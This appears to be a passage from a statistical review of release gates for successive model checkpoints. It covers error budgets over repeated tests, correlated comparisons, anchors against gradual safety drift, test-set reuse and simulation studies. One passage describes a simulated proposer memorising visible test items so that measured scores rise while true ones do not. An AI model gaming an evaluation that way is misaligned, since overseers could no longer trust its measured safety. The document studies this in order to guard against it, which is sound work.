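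Wu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on an image classifier, limiting the total probability of error to 5%. They tested the first new checkpoint with a limit of 2.5%. It was right on 3,941 test images that the old one got wrong and wrong on 954 that the old one got right, so it became the incumbent. The next candidate, tested with a limit of 0.83%, had looked 0.4 points better on development data. In the test, it was right on 401 images that the incumbent got wrong and wrong on 405 that the incumbent got right, so the incumbent stayed. These two attempts show that the procedure can be carried out, but they are too few to show how often it errs.

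Wu and colleagues test for improvement, so with probability at least 95% every adopted change raises the true score. For a release decision, the developer would replace the null hypothesis "no improvement" with "D is at least δ". The same proof then limits false releases, but the score can now decline because each release may lose up to δ.

#### What a smaller limit costs

The number of prompts needed grows slowly as the error limit αᵢ tightens, because the evidence that Wald's test requires grows only with the logarithm of 1/αᵢ. In the running example, testing an equally safe candidate takes about 1,060 prompts on average at a 5% limit and 2,200 at 0.25%. Under the α/(i(i + 1)) schedule, the twentieth test takes about 3,350 prompts and the hundredth about 4,560.

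But when the number of prompts is capped, a stricter error limit makes improvements harder to detect. Wu and colleagues calculated that with at most 512 observations, their test would detect a moderate improvement 29% of the time at a 5% limit, but only 4.6% of the time at 0.045%, the limit for the tenth attempt. No test could have exceeded 14.6% at that stricter limit. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each test is bounded in a suitable sense, a finite error budget allows only finitely many acceptances. A developer who plans an indefinite series of releases must therefore let the number of prompts per test grow or accept that approvals will eventually stop.

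### How successive tests share noise

The union bound holds under any dependence, but dependence affects how errors are distributed over the chain. Suppose a developer scores each checkpoint once and stores the score. Let eᵢ be the random error in checkpoint i's score, and assume these errors are independent, each with variance s².

If each candidate is compared with its predecessor, checkpoint 2's score enters two comparisons, whose errors are e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂. Each error has variance 2s², and their covariance is −s² because e₂ appears with opposite signs, so their correlation is −1/2. Comparisons further apart share no score, so their errors are uncorrelated.

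If every candidate's comparison is with one stored baseline, the errors are e₁ − e₀, e₂ − e₀ and so on. Now e₀ has the same sign everywhere, and any two comparisons have a correlation of +1/2. For twenty candidates exactly at the margin, each tested at 5%, the normal approximation gives these results:

| Comparison | Correlation | Chance of any false release | Average number of false releases, if any |
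|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh results for both checkpoints | 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| Predecessor's stored score | −1/2 between neighbours | 66% | 1.5 |
| One stored baseline | +1/2 between all pairs | 34% | 2.9 |

In every row of the table, the expected number of false releases is one. A shared baseline concentrates these errors in fewer series, so the developer more often completes all twenty tests without an error but makes several in a series that has any. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* describes the same pattern in trials that compare several drugs with one control group.

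Wrong decisions cluster because every candidate is compared with the same stored estimate of the baseline's unsafe rate, so an error in that estimate doesn't average out over more releases. If the estimate is too high by two of its own standard errors, every candidate looks safer by comparison, and one whose true unsafe rate is at the margin passes 37% of the time instead of 5%. Too low an estimate leads to a run of false holds.

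When the predecessor's stored score is reused, errors tend to alternate instead. A bad candidate that passes by luck has a stored score that makes it look safer than it is, and that score becomes the standard for the next candidate. The chance of a second false release immediately afterwards is about 0.1%. But in a fixed-size test with both error limits at 5%, a next candidate exactly as safe as the new incumbent has a 24% chance of being wrongly held back, up from 5%. After a hold, the incumbent stays the same, so its score enters the next comparison with the same sign, and the correlation between the two comparisons is +1/2.

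These values also apply when all checkpoints run on the same prompts, provided that the noise left after the shared difficulty cancels is independent across checkpoints and has the same variance for each. A developer can avoid the correlation by keeping the old weights and running both checkpoints on fresh prompts for each comparison, but this requires a second set of responses.

### When a milder correction is valid

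If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction allows each a slightly higher error limit, as it does when several independent systems are compared at once. For twenty tests, the limit rises from 0.25% to 0.256%. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, extend the correction to tests that arrive one at a time and find that it gains very little. With normally distributed errors, the correction remains valid if the tests are positively correlated, but negative correlation pushes the total error slightly above 5%. For two neighbouring tests with stored predecessors, it would be 5.06%.

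A developer with one stored baseline can gain more by using the correlation itself. If the correlation is exactly +1/2, each of five tests can have a limit of 1.27% instead of 1%. If the developer has measured the baseline on more prompts than the candidates, the correlation is lower and 1.27% is too high. The correction also does not change the clustering.

Tian and Ramdas save more of the budget with a method called ADDIS-Spending, which counts a test against the budget only if its p-value falls in a middle range. A small p-value means that results this good would be unlikely from an unacceptable candidate. Very high values usually come from candidates far beyond the margin, which had little chance of passing, and low values usually come from safe candidates, for which a false release is impossible. To make up for these exemptions, each counted test uses more of the budget than it would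 under Alpha-Spending. This reasoning requires independence, or at least local dependence, which *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) defines as dependence only between tests that are close together in time. A chain with stored predecessors can satisfy this condition, but a chain with one stored baseline can't, because every test depends on every other.

Returning the limit of a successful test to the budget is simpler and works under any dependence between tests. When a candidate passes, Tian and Ramdas's Online Fallback procedure adds its limit to that of the next test. If five tests start with 1% each and every candidate passes, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If the third candidate fails, its 3% is lost and the fourth test has only its own 1%.

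A later test can reuse the error limit of a test that led to a release. If the release was correct, the test caused no error and its limit is still available. If the release was false, the series already contains an error, and another one can't raise the chance of having at least one.

In the extreme case, the developer allocates the whole 5% error allowance to the first test. Every candidate then faces a 5% limit until one fails, after which no allowance remains. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a list of candidates in a fixed order. A false release can occur only if the first unacceptable candidate passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. However, a single false hold ends the series. With a 5% false hold rate per test, the chance that twenty safe candidates all pass is only 36%.

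*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) combines evidence across tests for a fixed set of hypotheses with independent streams of data. This could suit five candidates tested side by side on separate prompts, but not a chain in which each candidate depends on earlier decisions.

### Losses that every test allows

None of these corrections limits how far the model can drift. If measurement is perfect and each new checkpoint is just under one percentage point less safe than the last, every release is permissible, but five releases raise the unsafe rate from 4% to almost 9%. Noise lets smaller losses through too. If twenty candidates are each half a point less safe than the incumbent of the time, Wald's test passes about ten of them, which also raises the rate to about 9%, though none of the ten counts as a false release. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval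 policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to match the one approved before it.

The amount of drift depends on the anchor, which is the checkpoint or stored score that each candidate is tested against. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, compare three anchors: the incumbent, the starting version, and the best level reached so far (the "record"). Their system has scores in several categories, where higher is better. A candidate replaces the incumbent if its average score is higher by at least τ and no category score is more than η below its anchor.

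The result on the incumbent anchor uses two categories and assumes perfect measurement. Each candidate lowers one category by η and raises the other by η + 2τ. The average rises by τ and the loss is within tolerance, so the candidate passes. After k releases, the first category has fallen by kη, and this can continue as long as k(η + 2τ) is at most 1. With a tolerance of one point and a τ of 0.1 points, that allows 83 releases, in which a category could fall from 100% to 17%. The requirement that the average keep rising eventually stops the decline. A plain non-inferiority rule doesn't have that requirement, so it doesn't limit the total loss.

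#### The bounds for fixed and rising anchors

With the other two anchors, the loss stays bounded however many releases there are. Let ε be the largest error in any estimated score. Under the start anchor, no category ever falls more than η + 2ε below its starting level. The proof takes three steps:

1. The current checkpoint's true score is at least its estimate minus ε.
2. That estimate was at least the starting estimate minus η, or the checkpoint would not have passed.
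3. The starting estimate is at least the true starting score minus ε.

Adding these up gives a loss of at most η + 2ε. The starting estimate stays fixed, so the same argument applies to every release.

For the record anchor, Hamm and Zhang replace the starting level with the level of any earlier release. The record never falls, so when the current checkpoint passed, the record was at least as high as every earlier release's estimate. Therefore, no category is more than η + 2ε below the best level it has had.

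Neither bound can be improved. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and estimates can be off by 5. A starting checkpoint with a true score of 80% may be estimated at 75%, and a candidate with a true score of 68% may be estimated at 73%. The candidate passes because its estimate is only 2 points lower, but the true loss is 12 points, exactly 2 + 2 × 5.

The 2ε term matters a great deal when failures are rare. Hamm and Zhang bound ε with Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable scores possible. With one category, 2,165 prompts and 99% confidence at a single decision, ε is about 3.7 percentage points. The start anchor then guarantees only that the unsafe rate stays below about 12.4% (4 + 1 + 7.4), which is worse than five full losses of one point.

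The extra term is there because their category check compares point estimates. A developer can instead run a non-inferiority test against the anchor, the first release. This test already allows for sampling error, so the permitted loss is δ with nothing added, and an unacceptable candidate i has at most an αᵢ chance of passing. The anchor then stops tolerated losses from adding up, while the error budget does the same for errors.

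#### The price in rejected candidates

Hamm and Zhang prove that, given the same history and estimates, every candidate that passes under the record anchor also passes under the start anchor. They illustrate the difference between the anchors with a chain of 31 proposals, a tolerance of 2 points and perfect measurement. The first six proposals raise one category from 50% to 80%. Each of the other 25 lowers it by 1.9 points while raising the overall average by 0.8 points.

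| Anchor | Lowering proposals accepted | Final score in that category | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Start | 16 | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Record | 1 | 78.1% | 45.8% |

Which outcome is best depends on what the category measures. A developer would presumably give up the extra 19 points in the average if the category measures refusal of weapons requests, but probably not if it measures the tone of apologies.

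A fixed anchor can also block harmless updates. If earlier releases have used up half a point of a one-point margin, an exact copy of the incumbent is half a point worse than the anchor. With equal limits on the two error rates, that copy passes only half the time. The developer would have to recover some of the lost safety before it could count on another checkpoint passing.

The record anchor has another problem when the record is a stored estimate. Suppose five equally safe checkpoints are each scored on their own 2,165 prompts, with a standard error of 0.42 points per score. On average, the best of the five looks about 0.49 points safer than it is. An equally safe new checkpoint then appears about half a point worse than the record, and a half-point cutoff would reject it about half the time. In their simulations, Hamm and Zhang set the anchor one standard error below the estimate to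 keep noise from pushing it up. Keeping the record holder's weights and rerunning it on fresh prompts removes the bias.

### Using the same prompts again

All these calculations assume that each test uses fresh prompts. It then doesn't matter how much the developer has learned from earlier results, because the candidate is fixed before anyone draws its test prompts. But supplying enough fresh prompts is difficult, because good safety prompts take expert work and twenty releases may need tens of thousands of them.

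If the developer reuses the same test prompts, later candidates can overfit to them. Training on the prompts that the last candidate failed is the most direct cause, and may fix only those failures. Trying many variants and keeping those that score well has a similar effect, even if no one reads the prompts.

Drawing a new random sample from a fixed pool only partly solves this. Wu and colleagues show that the test remains valid for the pool, even when prompts recur, as long as the draws come after the candidate is frozen. But a candidate that has adapted to the pool is in fact safer on the pool, and the test can't show whether it is also safer on other requests.

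#### Revealing only accept or reject

The developer can reuse a test set safely by hiding the scores and prompts from whoever builds the candidates and revealing only whether each candidate passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe the possible candidates as a tree. The tree has one first candidate, two possible second candidates (one for each result of the first test), four possible third candidates, and so on, for a total of 2ᵀ − 1 over T tests.

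Once the developer's other information is fixed, each candidate in the tree doesn't depend on the prompts, so an ordinary test of it is valid. The developer doesn't know in advance which path they will follow, but dividing α among all the candidates in the tree keeps the total error probability within α on any path. With α at 5%, a tree for five tests has 31 candidates, so the error limit for each test is 5%/31, or 0.16%. For twenty tests, the limit is about 0.000005% each.

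Even so, a reused set can need far fewer prompts in total. With fixed-size tests, a 2% flip rate and a 5% false hold rate, the running example gives:

| Releases | Fresh prompts, all tests together | One reused set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,800 | 4,200 |
| 20 | 79,300 | 9,700 |

Hiding the scores is not enough to prevent overfitting without the stricter limits. Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who tried to overfit to 100 observations while learning only whether each of 50 modifications passed. The original model was ideal, so every change made it worse. With an uncorrected 10% limit per test, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 on a standard accuracy measure, while the true value had fallen by 0.025 on average.

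They also tried milder corrections on a developer whose updates were mostly beneficial. Out of 15 possible tests, the plain Bonferroni correction approved two modifications on average. Recycling, which passes the error limits of successful tests on to later tests, raised the average to 4.5. Also allowing for correlation between modifications raised it to between 5 and 5.5. Most of the gain came from recycling, which doesn't require knowing the correlations.

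#### Counting only the likely histories

The tree is smaller if one of the two answers is rare. *TAME* contains a bound for a test set that the developer replaces after k acceptances. At most (T + 1)ᵏ histories are then possible over T tests, so allowing another acceptance raises the bound much more than allowing another rejection. The idea goes back to SparseValidate, a method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that reveals information about the test set only when validation fails.

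A developer who expects most candidates to pass, with few holds, can plan to replace the prompt set after the third hold. Twenty tests would then involve at most 1,350 possible candidates instead of about a million, and the reused set in the table would need about 6,300 prompts instead of 9,700.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, divide the budget unevenly over the histories. Before round t, if p candidates have already won promotion and each round has K candidates, each comparison gets

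α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p successful rounds. With eight candidates per round and a 5% budget, a comparison in the first round gets about 0.16%. In round 100, after three promotions, it gets about four in ten quadrillion.

Sun and colleagues tested this method with a language model that proposed changes to a forest-cover classifier over 200 rounds. They judged every change on the same 2,000 examples, repeated the experiment 30 times, and checked each promotion on separate data. Always promoting the candidate with the largest measured gain led to 75 false promotions, nearly a fifth of all promotions under that rule. The tested method made no false promotions and ended with almost the same accuracy. Dividing the budget evenly over all 1,600 comparisons also led to none, but accuracy rose by only 2.4 points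 instead of 7.0.

The uneven division probably explains much of that difference, because it allows 50 times as much error per comparison in the first round, when large improvements are still easy to find. An uncorrected paired test at 5% made only four false promotions in about 190. This proposer's behavior seems to have been far from the worst case that the theory guards against. A safety team has less reason to rely on being far from the worst case, since its candidates often come from deliberate attempts to fix the failures found in the last test.

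Those attempts are also the main obstacle to using a hidden set. Engineers need to read unsafe responses to fix them, and anything they read is no longer hidden. They would need one set of prompts for diagnosis and another for deciding releases.

### A plan for five releases

Suppose the developer in the running example expects to release five successive checkpoints and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is at least one point less safe than the first version. That first version is the anchor. The developer keeps its weights and runs it beside each candidate on fresh prompts with the current grader, so stored scores can't distort the comparison. Each test starts with an error limit of 1%, which passes to later tests if the candidate succeeds.

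The anchor makes the later tests longer, because checkpoints that are further apart disagree on more prompts. Neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of 0.74 between their outcomes. If the correlation falls by the same factor with each further update, it is 0.22 by the fifth, and the flip rate against the first version rises from 2% to 6%. For candidates exactly as safe as the first version, the average numbers of prompts are:

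| Release | Flip rate against the first version | Limit on false release | Wald's test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1% | 1,670 | 2,030 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 2% | 2,450 | 2,820 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 3% | 2,870 | 3,270 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 4% | 3,080 | 3,520 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 5% | 3,170 | 3,630 |
| Total | | | 13,240 | 15,270 |

The figures for the betting test assume well-chosen stakes. The betting test is the better choice here, even though it needs 2,000 more prompts, because Wald's test depends on the developer's guess about how the flip rate will grow. Without recycling, Wald's test would need about 17,900 prompts. With a 5% false hold rate, the probability that five equally safe candidates all pass is about 77%. If one fails, the next test falls back to its own 1%, and a repaired version of the failed candidate counts as a new test.

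With the incumbent as the anchor and the same limits, Wald's test would need only about 6,540 prompts, but the total rise could reach almost five points. To keep the total rise to one point with this anchor, the developer would have to set the margin at 0.2 points per release. That multiplies the number of prompts by 25, to about 163,000, so the fixed anchor needs roughly a twelfth as many prompts for the same protection.

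If the model has already drifted and the fourth release is half a point less safe than the first version, an identical fifth checkpoint passes only half the time. Wald's test takes about 5,200 prompts on average to reach that decision. The developer may then be tempted to make the current checkpoint the new anchor. Doing so after every five releases would allow safety to fall by one point per cycle, so moving the anchor needs to be justified in terms of harm, just as the margin does.

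## Simulation studies: how often the rules err

The error rates in the preceding sections come from formulas that use approximations, such as treating flips as normally distributed. A simulation can check those rates. The researcher chooses the true difference between two systems, generates evaluation results with that difference, applies the release rule, and repeats this thousands of times. Because the researcher knows whether each simulated candidate was acceptable, counting the wrong decisions gives the error rate directly. This can't be done with real checkpoints because their true unsafe rates are unknown.

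The count also has sampling error. If a rule errs 5% of the time, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and about 3 points with 50. A more serious limit is that a simulation includes only the noise that the researcher programmed. Zhang and colleagues, for example, constructed two models that share nearly all their noise, and found that pairing them cut the variance of the difference by a factor of 200. In Kotawala's leaderboard data, the median factor was 2.15. The simulation confirms the formula for paired variance, but measuring how much noise real checkpoints share requires data from those checkpoints.

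### Several alternatives against a standard

Kim tested the sequential procedure for comparing alternatives with a standard on normally distributed scores, with 2 to 100 alternatives, a first stage of ten observations per system and a target of 95% correct selections. Kim simulated each setting 1,000 times. Many settings were deliberately hard. In some, the best system led every other system by exactly δ, and in others the standard and all the alternatives were tied.

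The procedure met its target. In a few settings it chose correctly only 94.4% or 94.6% of the time, but a shortfall that small can easily occur by chance in 1,000 repetitions. When Kim reran those settings 100,000 times, the rate was about 95.3%.

Kim also varied the correlation between systems that run on the same inputs, and compared the procedure with an older two-stage one by Nelson and Goldsman. These are the average total numbers of observations with five alternatives, when the best leads by δ and the others have increasing variances:

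| Correlation between systems | Kim's procedure | Two-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 1,225 | 4,056 |
| 0.02 | 1,245 | 3,070 |
| 0.25 | 941 | 2,351 |
| 0.50 | 620 | 1,572 |
| 0.75 | 331 | 835 |

At a correlation of 0.02, Kim's procedure gains nothing from shared inputs. At 0.75, the number of observations it needs falls by a factor of 3.7 compared with independent runs, close to the factor of four that the variance formula gives for systems with equal variances. The two-stage procedure's observations also fall by a factor of 3.7 between correlations of 0.02 and 0.75. Its total reduction is larger because it already needs a quarter fewer observations at 0.02 than with independent runs. A correlation that weak can't explain the drop, which probably occurs because Kim used a different version of the procedure for correlated systems that pools all the variance estimates.

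A developer can treat the incumbent's unsafe rate as known and run only the candidates. In theory, this takes fewer observations than running the incumbent as well only if the correlation between their runs is below 0.5. Kim's simulations agree with the theory. With independent runs, treating the standard as known reduced the total from 1,225 observations to 673, but running the standard as well took 620 at a correlation of 0.5 and 331 at 0.75. The correlation in the running example is 0.74, so running the incumbent alongside the candidate is the better choice.

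Kim did not simulate the case in which the alternatives share inputs and the standard's value is known, because Nelson and Goldsman had shown that easy inputs could then make every alternative look good. Kim recommends independent runs whenever the standard's value is known.

It is doubtful how far the 95% carries over to safety tests. As noted earlier, ten prompts usually contain no flips at a 2% flip rate, and Malone and colleagues' related procedure missed its target on yes-or-no outcomes. Kim also gave every pair of systems the same correlation, which favours the rival two-stage procedure.

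### Many categories in one test

Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate with a separate tolerance for each category of examples (they call the categories slices). Every paired difference was either +0.2 or −0.2, and the tolerated loss was 0.02. In the harmful scenario, one category had a true loss of 0.022, just beyond the tolerance, and all the others had improved by 0.08. With 512 examples per category and 20,000 trials, the rules released the harmful candidate this often:

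| Rule | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule misses harm more often as categories are added, because the developer divides the 5% limit on false alarms among them. With 32 categories, blocking the release requires much stronger evidence of harm in any one category. The non-inferiority rule doesn't need to divide its limit, because a harmful candidate must pass in every category, including the one in which it is harmful, and it passes that one at most 5% of the time.

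Requiring a pass in every category makes false holds more common. When the true change was a small improvement of 0.01 in every category, the non-inferiority rule released the candidate 96% of the time with one category, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Raising the number of examples to 2,048 per category brought all three rates close to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues then made the categories dependent by letting them share some or all of their random draws. With 32 categories, the results were:

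| Share of draws in common | Harmful candidate released | Safe candidate released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 24% |
| Half | 2.8% | 63% |
| All | 2.8% | 96% |

When the categories share all their draws, the safe candidate's 32 categories pass or fail together, so it effectively faces one test. The harmful candidate's chance of passing still depends on its one bad category, so this kind of dependence affects only how often safe candidates pass.

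#### When several tests look for the same flaw

That reassuring result depends on each category having its own valid test. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, models a different design, in which every test is an imperfect check for the same flaw, and calculates the results rather than simulating them. In the example, a developer has 500 checkpoints, 490 of them flawed, and releases those that pass all 12 benchmarks. A flawed checkpoint passes any one benchmark 30% of the time.

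If the benchmarks erred independently, a flawed checkpoint would pass all 12 with probability 0.3¹², and the expected number of false releases would be about 0.0003. In Pollanen's model, each checkpoint has a hidden tendency to pass or fail, which makes the benchmark results correlated. The expected number of false releases rises to 0.4 at a correlation of 0.2 and to 4.3 at a correlation of 0.4. A flaw that escapes one benchmark tends to escape the others, so a developer who treats passes as independent evidence can underestimate false releases by orders of magnitude. Adding benchmarks does little to fix this. In a related example, reaching a 99% chance that a released checkpoint is acceptable takes 8 tests if they are independent but 5,182 if their correlation is 0.5, and with that many tests fewer than one good checkpoint in ten passes.

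### Many candidates, and too little data

In the search over 100 harmful candidates described earlier, Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing the error limit by 100 to correct for the number of candidates. This reduced the share of trials with a harmful release from 97.5% to 3.0%.

The simulated candidates had independent results, which makes the uncorrected figure of 97.5% higher than it would be for real checkpoints from one training run. That figure implies that each candidate passed about 3.6% of the time. If the results had a correlation of one half, as when all candidates share one stored baseline, the normal approximation would put the uncorrected figure at about 48%. The correction is still necessary, but an uncorrected search would err less often on real checkpoints than it did in the simulation.

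Zhang and colleagues also tested their procedure on tiny neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained an incumbent, trained it further, and blended the old and new weights to produce a candidate. The test set had only 35 to 37 images of each digit, and the tolerance was 3 percentage points per digit. In the first version, the further training used only the digits 0 to 4, and the network lost much of its accuracy on the other five. In the second, it used all ten digits, and average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.9% before blending. They ran each version with five random seeds, and the procedure kept the incumbent in all ten runs.

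The candidates had no realistic chance of passing because the test used the conservative Hoeffding's inequality, which with 36 images adds an allowance of 41 points for sampling error. A candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that reducing the allowance to 3 points takes about 6,658 images per digit. A less conservative test would need fewer images, but still more than 36. Even if the two networks disagreed on only 5% of images, the standard error with 36 images would be 3.7 points, which is larger than the tolerance.

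The experiment shows that the fallback to the incumbent works, but it cannot show how often a well-powered test errs on real models. The simulated data also yield far more informative results than safety data. Every simulated example favoured one model or the other, so all 512 were informative, whereas 512 prompts in the running example give about ten informative results.

### Approval policies for a series of updates

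Feng and colleagues simulated what happens over a long series of updates, in their 2019 study of medical software. The software classifies patients as ill or healthy, and its two scores are sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if neither score falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises. The study compares six policies:

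- **Blind:** approve every update.
- **Fixed:** keep the first version for good.
- **Reset:** approve an update that passes a 5% test against the version now in use.
- **Baseline:** approve an update that passes a 5% test against the first version.
- **BAC** (bad approval count): test each update against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and limit the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods to 0.2.
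- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios): use the same comparisons, but allow more errors after updates that have proved clearly better than the previous benchmark.

An approval is bad if the approved version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. This definition covers bio-creep, the build-up of small tolerated losses. Feng and colleagues consider bio-creep a greater danger for software than for drugs because software is quick and easy to update.

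In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two scores alternating. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the version in use, but accepting a series of them lowered both scores. In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The bad approvals below are averages for the worst 15-period window:

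| Policy | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | not reported | 15.0 | 71.1% |
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.3 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

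Under gradual decline, Reset consistently led to bio-creep, and each score fell by about 7 points over 200 periods. Baseline prevented nearly all of that loss, but in the second simulation it made far more bad approvals than Reset, because the models had become much better than the first version and an update could lose most of that improvement and still pass. A developer who compares every new checkpoint with the first release runs the same risk once later releases have become safer.

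BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they compare each update with all earlier approvals, but they were slower to adopt good updates. When every proposal improved both scores by 4 points, average sensitivity over the series was 79.0% with Blind, 77.1% with Reset and 75.3% with BAC, although all three ended at about 80%.

Feng and colleagues also simulated proposals that were worse than the current version on average, in a population that changed over time. When the proposals stayed worse throughout, BAC made almost no errors. But when the models' ranking kept reversing, so that a bad update sometimes looked better, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the first version. The gap depends partly on when the simulation stopped; averaged over the whole series, it was only 2.5 points. An error guarantee based on last month's users doesn't protect against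 a change in what users ask for.

Each simulation ran only 50 times. Zero bad approvals in 50 runs is compatible with a true chance of up to about 6% per run, so the table can be used to distinguish Reset from BAC but not to verify a 5% error limit. The limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals is also four times the error budget in the running example.

### How losses build up over hundreds of decisions

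Hamm and Zhang ran many more repetitions, 500 per setting, with 300 decisions in each. A program proposed random changes to a simulated system with six categories of tasks, whose success rates started between 20% and 60%. Each test used 100 items per category, and the tolerance was 5 points. Half of the items had a difficulty shared by the old and new versions, which gave a correlation of 0.5. They counted a category as lost if its true score was ever more than 20 points below its starting level.

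The theorems described earlier predict that losses can accumulate when the anchor is the incumbent, but not when it is the starting version or the best level so far. The simulation measures how quickly this happens. In the hardest setting, where changes that help one category often harm others, and with systems built from a set of separate skills, the results were:

| Rule | Category lost within 100 decisions | Within 300 decisions | Final gain in average score |
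|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any measured gain in the average | 97% | 98% | 19 points |
| Require a clear gain in the average | 50% | 82% | 12 points |
| Also check categories against the incumbent | 15% | 58% | 8 points |
| Also check categories against the start | under 1% | under 1% | 2 points |
| Also check categories against the record | under 1% | under 1% | 2 points |

With two other kinds of simulated system, checking against the incumbent lost a category in 20% and 24% of runs, even though the rule accepted only about ten changes per run. How much a fixed anchor reduced improvement varied widely. In the table it removes most of the improvement, but for a system tuned in small continuous steps, the average gain was 31 points with the start anchor and 35 with the incumbent anchor.

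The start anchor has the weakness that Feng and colleagues found in Baseline. With milder conflict between categories, some category fell more than 20 points below its best level in up to 66% of runs, compared with at most 2% under the record anchor. Many losses were temporary. In the same setting, the rule that accepts any measured gain lost a category at some point in 67% of runs for the skill-based systems, but a category was still lost at the end in only 5%. A developer who tests only the latest release would miss temporary losses that affected users of earlier releases.

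A fixed anchor failed when the proposer could see the test items. Hamm and Zhang let the proposer memorise some of them, which raised the measured scores without changing the true ones. A start anchor on those items then lost a category in 68% of runs, about as often as a rule with no anchor.

These results are too coarse for a one-point safety margin. In the hardest setting, even with the start anchor, at least one category fell more than 5 points below its starting score in 73% to 96% of runs, and more than 10 points below in 33% to 46%. With 100 items, a category's score has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the rule compared estimates without fully allowing for that error.

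Hamm and Zhang also ran a strict version with the large allowances their theorems require. None of 608,743 accepted changes lowered the true average. With 100 items per category, the strict rules accepted only one change in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items and moderate conflict, the start anchor achieved 86% of the improvement perfect measurement would have allowed. The allowances appear to be about twice as large as necessary in these problems, since halving the allowance for the average still produced no errors.

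### A release gate that ignores pairing

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate that a consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate calculates a Bayesian probability that the candidate's pass rate is more than 3 points below the incumbent's. In its stricter setting, the gate blocks the candidate if that probability is at least 80%, sends it to a person for review if the probability is between 40% and 80%, and otherwise approves it.

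Zeloni and colleagues simulated this gate 1,000 times for each of several test sizes. The incumbent passed 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the category, and the candidate was 5 points worse, equally good or 5 points better. They compared the gate with a naive rule that approved the candidate if its measured pass rate was at most 3 points lower than the incumbent's.

| Candidate | Cases | Naive rule approves | Gate approves |
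|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Equally good | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% |
| Equally good | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% |

The gate was safer than the naive rule at every size tested, but it still approved between a fifth and a third of the worse candidates, mostly because of its 40% threshold. With a weak prior, approving a candidate when the probability of harm is below 40% is roughly a non-inferiority test with an error limit of 40%. A 5% threshold would reduce wrong approvals at 200 cases to about 1%, by the normal approximation, but would approve only about 22% of equally good candidates. As in the digits experiment, the test set is too small for both error rates to be low. With a more lenient threshold of 50%, the gate approved 30% to 44% of the worse candidates, which was no better than the naive rule.

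The gate treats the two systems' results as independent even when both answered the same questions. Zeloni and colleagues say this is cautious because it overstates the uncertainty of the difference and so sends more candidates to review. Their simulation cannot test that argument, because the simulated results were independent too, but a rough calculation supports it. With a correlation of 0.74 between outcomes, as in the running example, the same gate at 200 cases would approve about 6% of the worse candidates instead of 22%, and would approve nearly 90% of the equally good ones. The published error rates are therefore probably too high for tests on shared questions. A paired version, which Zeloni and colleagues leave to future work, could set its cutoff using the smaller variance of the difference.

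### Which kinds of dependence the simulations cover

The studies differ in what they allow to vary together:

| Study | Dependence included | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Systems run on the same inputs | Fewer observations, same error rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Categories within one test | Safe candidates pass more often |
| Feng and colleagues (2019) | Updates that build on earlier approvals | Gradual decline under Reset |
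| Feng and colleagues (2022) | Updates fitted to a reused test set | More false approvals without correction |
| Hamm and Zhang | Shared items, a stored starting score, changes fitted to visible items | Lost categories without a fixed anchor or hidden items |
| Zeloni and colleagues | None | Not tested |

None of these studies simulates correlation between prompts in the same category, such as variants of one request. Hong and colleagues did simulate such clusters, but for confidence intervals and not for a release rule that can stop early. The earlier estimate that modest clustering raises the false release rate of Wald's test from 5% to 19% therefore comes only from a formula. The simulations also omit a grader that favours one checkpoint's style.

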